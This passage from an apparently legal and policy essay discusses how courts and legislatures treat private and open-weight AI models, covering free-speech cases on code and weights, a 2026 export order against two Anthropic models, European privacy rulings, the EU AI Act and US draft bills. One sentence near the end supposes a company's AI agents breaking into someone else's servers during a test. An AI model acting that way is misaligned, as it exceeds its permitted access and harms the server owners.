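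Supporters' own arguments make the criticism somewhat more credible. In the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025), Taylor Barkley, also of the Abundance Institute, argues that these laws will help states compete for data centres and the investment they bring. Barkley notes that the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of conservative state legislators and businesses, has published a model bill for other states to copy. Chinault denies that HB 1124 favours large companies, and says restrictions on computing usually hurt students, researchers and small firms first because they can least afford to comply.

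A home user and a cloud company would each benefit from a court ruling against the logging rule. But if the purpose were to protect private thought, legislators could have limited the right to individuals and barred requirements that AI providers keep records of conversations. Montana's Act does neither. It protects a person's control of a machine but does not change the privacy of hosted chats.

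### Code as speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech against both federal and state governments. Whether it protects the publication of model weights depends partly on two cases that arose from the encryption controls of the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The government told him to get a licence first. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges held that the source code was speech, because programmers use it to explain their ideas. They struck down the licensing system because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and did not let applicants challenge a refusal in court.

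Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The judges in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) agreed that source code was speech, but did not decide whether the rules were unlawful. They said the government could regulate code for what it does when it runs, provided the rules met a less demanding test called intermediate scrutiny. The rules must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not restrict speech much more than that interest requires.

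Neither case gives developers as much protection as campaigners sometimes suppose. The full appeal court withdrew the *Bernstein* ruling to rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed the export rules. The *Junger* ruling stands, but it allows a good deal of regulation. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeal court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against a magazine that had posted it. The order concerned the program's ability to unlock DVDs rather than the information its code conveyed to other programmers.

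### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights are primarily instructions for a machine. A programmer can learn how Bernstein's encryption works by reading his code, but nobody could learn anything similar by reading the numbers in Kimi K3. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a law against transmitting dangerous weights would target the abilities they provide. If courts have upheld such laws for source code, they should find it easier to uphold them for weights.

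A model's unreadability does not settle the matter, because nobody can read the grooves of a vinyl record either, and a government that banned a record would plainly be restricting music. The better distinction is that a model produces sentences its developer never wrote or even imagined, whereas a record plays what a musician chose to express.

Another article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that language models themselves have a strong claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. It concludes that courts should apply strict scrutiny, which would still allow governments to regulate AI in some cases. A law against publishing one model that had helped novices grow a virus might survive that test, but a ban on publishing any open weights would almost certainly fail, because it would cover thousands of models too weak to hurt anybody.

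The disagreement over whether model weights are speech matters more for broad restrictions than for narrow ones. Under intermediate scrutiny, a testing rule would have a good chance of being upheld, while a ban on all open weights would be doubtful. If weights were not speech, legislators could ban them for almost any reasonable purpose, though a ban might still face objections about its effect on people who use models to write or find information.

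The purpose of a law matters too. If Congress banned a Chinese model because its answers favoured the Chinese Communist Party, it would be trying to keep ideas from Americans, whatever the legal status of the weights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law requiring the post office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee sent in a card asking for it. The Court thought people would be reluctant to put their names on such a card. A rule that made people register with the government before asking a model about politics would have the same defect.

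Vagle accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This is fair, and it is also prudent, because a system without them could be struck down if a court later decided that weights were speech, perhaps just when the government needed it.

The usual protections come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which involved a cinema owner who showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that a censor who wants to stop a film must go to court and prove the case, that any ban before the ruling must be brief, and that the court must decide promptly. For an AI model, an agency might have sixty days to finish its tests, then have to approve publication or persuade a judge to forbid it.

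However, the comparison with films fails if the agency misses its deadline, because a court can stop later showings of a film released by mistake but cannot recall published weights. A fair law might therefore let a judge extend the deadline if early tests gave specific reasons for alarm, but not simply because the agency was short of staff.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The export-control order of 12 June 2026 against Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, shows what can happen without such protections. The order barred foreign nationals from both models three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, and it led the company to switch them off worldwide. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, it was the first export control to target particular AI models instead of chips.

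The company called the order disproportionate. It made what amounts to an argument about marginal risk, that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the ability that worried the government. It also warned that the government's reasoning could "halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". Three days later, about a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar complaint in an open letter, saying that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

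The government then relaxed the controls, and Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. No court had to rule on the order. American export law exempts these decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge agency actions in court, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution. A company that needs its next licence from the same officials also has good reason to negotiate instead of suing.

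The government may have been right to worry in this episode. An agency that discovers a serious danger may have to act within hours and may be unable to publish the evidence. But it could still go to a judge within a few days, as *Freedman* requires of film censors. Without that step, outsiders cannot tell whether the government lifted the order because the danger had passed, because it had never existed or because the company had agreed to something in return.

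The order probably also made decentralised AI more attractive. Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic's models went offline, and cited the order as proof that customers could not rely on American AI. Its shares rose 33%.

In August 2026, new Trump administration guidelines asked the makers of the most capable closed American models to submit them voluntarily for testing before release, but exempted open-weight models from American companies (Ramkumar, 2026, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*). The argument from irreversibility would instead suggest treating open models more strictly than closed ones. Federal policy in 2026 was therefore not a consistent campaign against private AI, though nothing prevented the next set of guidelines from reversing the exemption.

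Legal rights may also matter less in an emergency than lawyers hope. thezvi expects that American officials would work around, override or ignore court rulings on AI if the rulings were unacceptable enough. thezvi is predicting this, not defending it, but the prediction gives judges a reason to prefer rules that a frightened government could accept.

### Private messages in Europe

The European court case closest to the logging rule concerned encrypted messages. Russian law required messaging services to keep records of all users' communications for a year and their contents for six months, and to help the security services decrypt them. In 2017 the Federal Security Service ordered Telegram to provide the means to decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram refused, saying it could not read their "secret chats", which only the sender and recipient could decrypt, without creating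 a weakness that would affect all its users.

Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user who was not suspected of any wrongdoing, challenged the order and took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the court unanimously held that Russia had violated his right to respect for private life. It accepted that Russia had legitimate aims, including national security and the prevention of crime, but ruled against it because the means were disproportionate.

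The judges objected to the storage of everyone's messages, and held that it interfered with Podchasov's rights even if no official ever looked at them. They also found that the law did too little to prevent abuse, because the security services could reach the stored data without showing the company a warrant. They reasoned that weakening encryption to catch six suspects would expose everyone who used the service, including people who posed no threat, and that criminals might exploit the weakness. They noted that investigators had other ways to get a suspect's messages without weakening encryption for everybody else.

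The logging rule has the same defect. It would store millions of people's conversations to find a few attackers, and a European government would struggle to explain why it could not investigate suspects or restrict the most dangerous models instead. Requiring a backdoor in every private inference service would face nearly the same objection as the order to Telegram.

The judgment has limits. Podchasov was writing to other people, and a government could argue that a conversation with a model deserves less protection, although the contents may be just as intimate. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the same court also allowed governments to intercept communications in bulk if independent authorities approved and supervised it, so a logging law with strict safeguards would have a better chance of being upheld than Russia's. *Podchasov* would be less help to someone challenging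 a ban on publishing a dangerous model, because a right to keep messages private does not include a right to particular software.

The judgment was also of little practical use to Podchasov, since Russia had ceased to be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights in 2022.

### Open models under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI companies and professional users, but it expressly exempts people who use an AI system for a purely personal, non-professional activity from the duties it places on users. Someone who runs a model at home to plan a holiday does not need to register it, keep a log or tell anybody. European legislators chose not to treat unmonitored use as a danger in itself.

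They also relaxed some rules for developers of open models. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on their models. Developers are exempt if they publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information about the model's design and use, but they must still respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

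The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold DeepSeek-V3 did not reach. The developer of a model with systemic risk, whether open or closed, must test it, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can try to persuade the European Commission that the model is safe enough to be exempt from these duties.

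This is a version of the testing rule, and it burdens private use only as a side effect. However, the Act also lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power can be effective for a hosted model, but the Commission would have to use it before an open model is published for it to have much effect.

### Forbidding a tool and forbidding private use

Criminal law already forbids people to possess certain things in private, and lawmakers have begun to extend these bans to AI tools. The British government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contained an offence of possessing, making or supplying a program made or adapted to create images of child sexual abuse. The maximum sentence was five years in prison.

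The wording "made or adapted" covers an image generator that someone has retrained on pictures of abused children, but not an ordinary one that a determined user could misuse. It therefore resembles the test of core function that Simester and von Hirsch propose, and it follows the advice of Kapoor and colleagues to act against specially adapted models. A rule based on model size would work much worse. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, from the American government's telecommunications agency, points out that people make these images with models that have far fewer than the ten billion parameters (weights) that the government had used to define the most worrying models.

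Even this narrow offence needs exceptions. A company that wants to check whether its model can produce such images might have to commit a crime to do so. In November 2025 the British government therefore proposed letting authorised testers run these checks lawfully.

A ban of this kind would do little harm to innocent users, because nobody needs such a program to write letters or learn chemistry. But a law against running any model in private would take a general tool from people who had done nothing wrong.

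American courts have drawn a similar line for books and films. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for possessing obscene films at home, because the state may not control what people read or watch at home merely to protect their minds. But in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court allowed states to punish the private possession of child pornography, because Ohio's purpose was to protect children by destroying the market for the pictures, not to improve viewers' thoughts.

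In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), prosecutors accused a Wisconsin man of using Stable Diffusion, a local, open model, to make obscene images of children who did not exist. The judge relied on *Stanley* to dismiss the charge of possessing the images at home, but let the charges of producing and distributing them go ahead. The government appealed the dismissal.

*Stanley* would strongly support the defenders of private AI if a model counted as something like a library. But the Court added that states may still forbid people to keep drugs, guns or stolen goods at home. Most models are much more like a library than like these goods, and a law against having them because of the ideas they might give their owners would directly conflict with *Stanley*. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus would be closer to the forbidden goods, because the state's concern would be what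 happened outside the house.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

The most ambitious American proposal so far would regulate developers rather than people at home. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, promised civil penalties, government oversight with due process, and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Targeted News Service carried their announcement of the draft text on 2 December. The text is a discussion draft that the sponsors have published for comment before introducing a bill, so it has no legal force.

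Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe its main provisions. Government evaluators would work inside the leading AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how quickly a company's models became more capable and require meaningful human oversight of its research.

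Two other bills would create a similar regulator but rely on independent organisations for testing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three to the licensing system in *Bernstein*. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, these proposals mainly target developers of advanced models, and a person who runs an older model at home could continue to do so. None of the proposals is a logging rule. Whether the SAFE AI Act suppressed private AI would depend largely on the standards officials wrote under it, and on whether good open models could meet them.

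The draft's liability rules could also discourage developers from publishing weights. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. This is reasonable when a company's agents break into somebody else's servers during a test, but harsh if it also covers copies that strangers have retrained.

All three proposals would let states keep stricter laws and adopt stronger protections. Montana would still have to justify any further restriction under its Right to Compute Act, but federal officials could block a model without meeting that test.

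The draft's emergency power would also begin almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the ordinary testing system would start in September 2028. Since open models have recently trailed closed ones by less than a year, developers could lawfully publish several more generations of open models before then, unless the Commerce Secretary used the emergency power to stop them.
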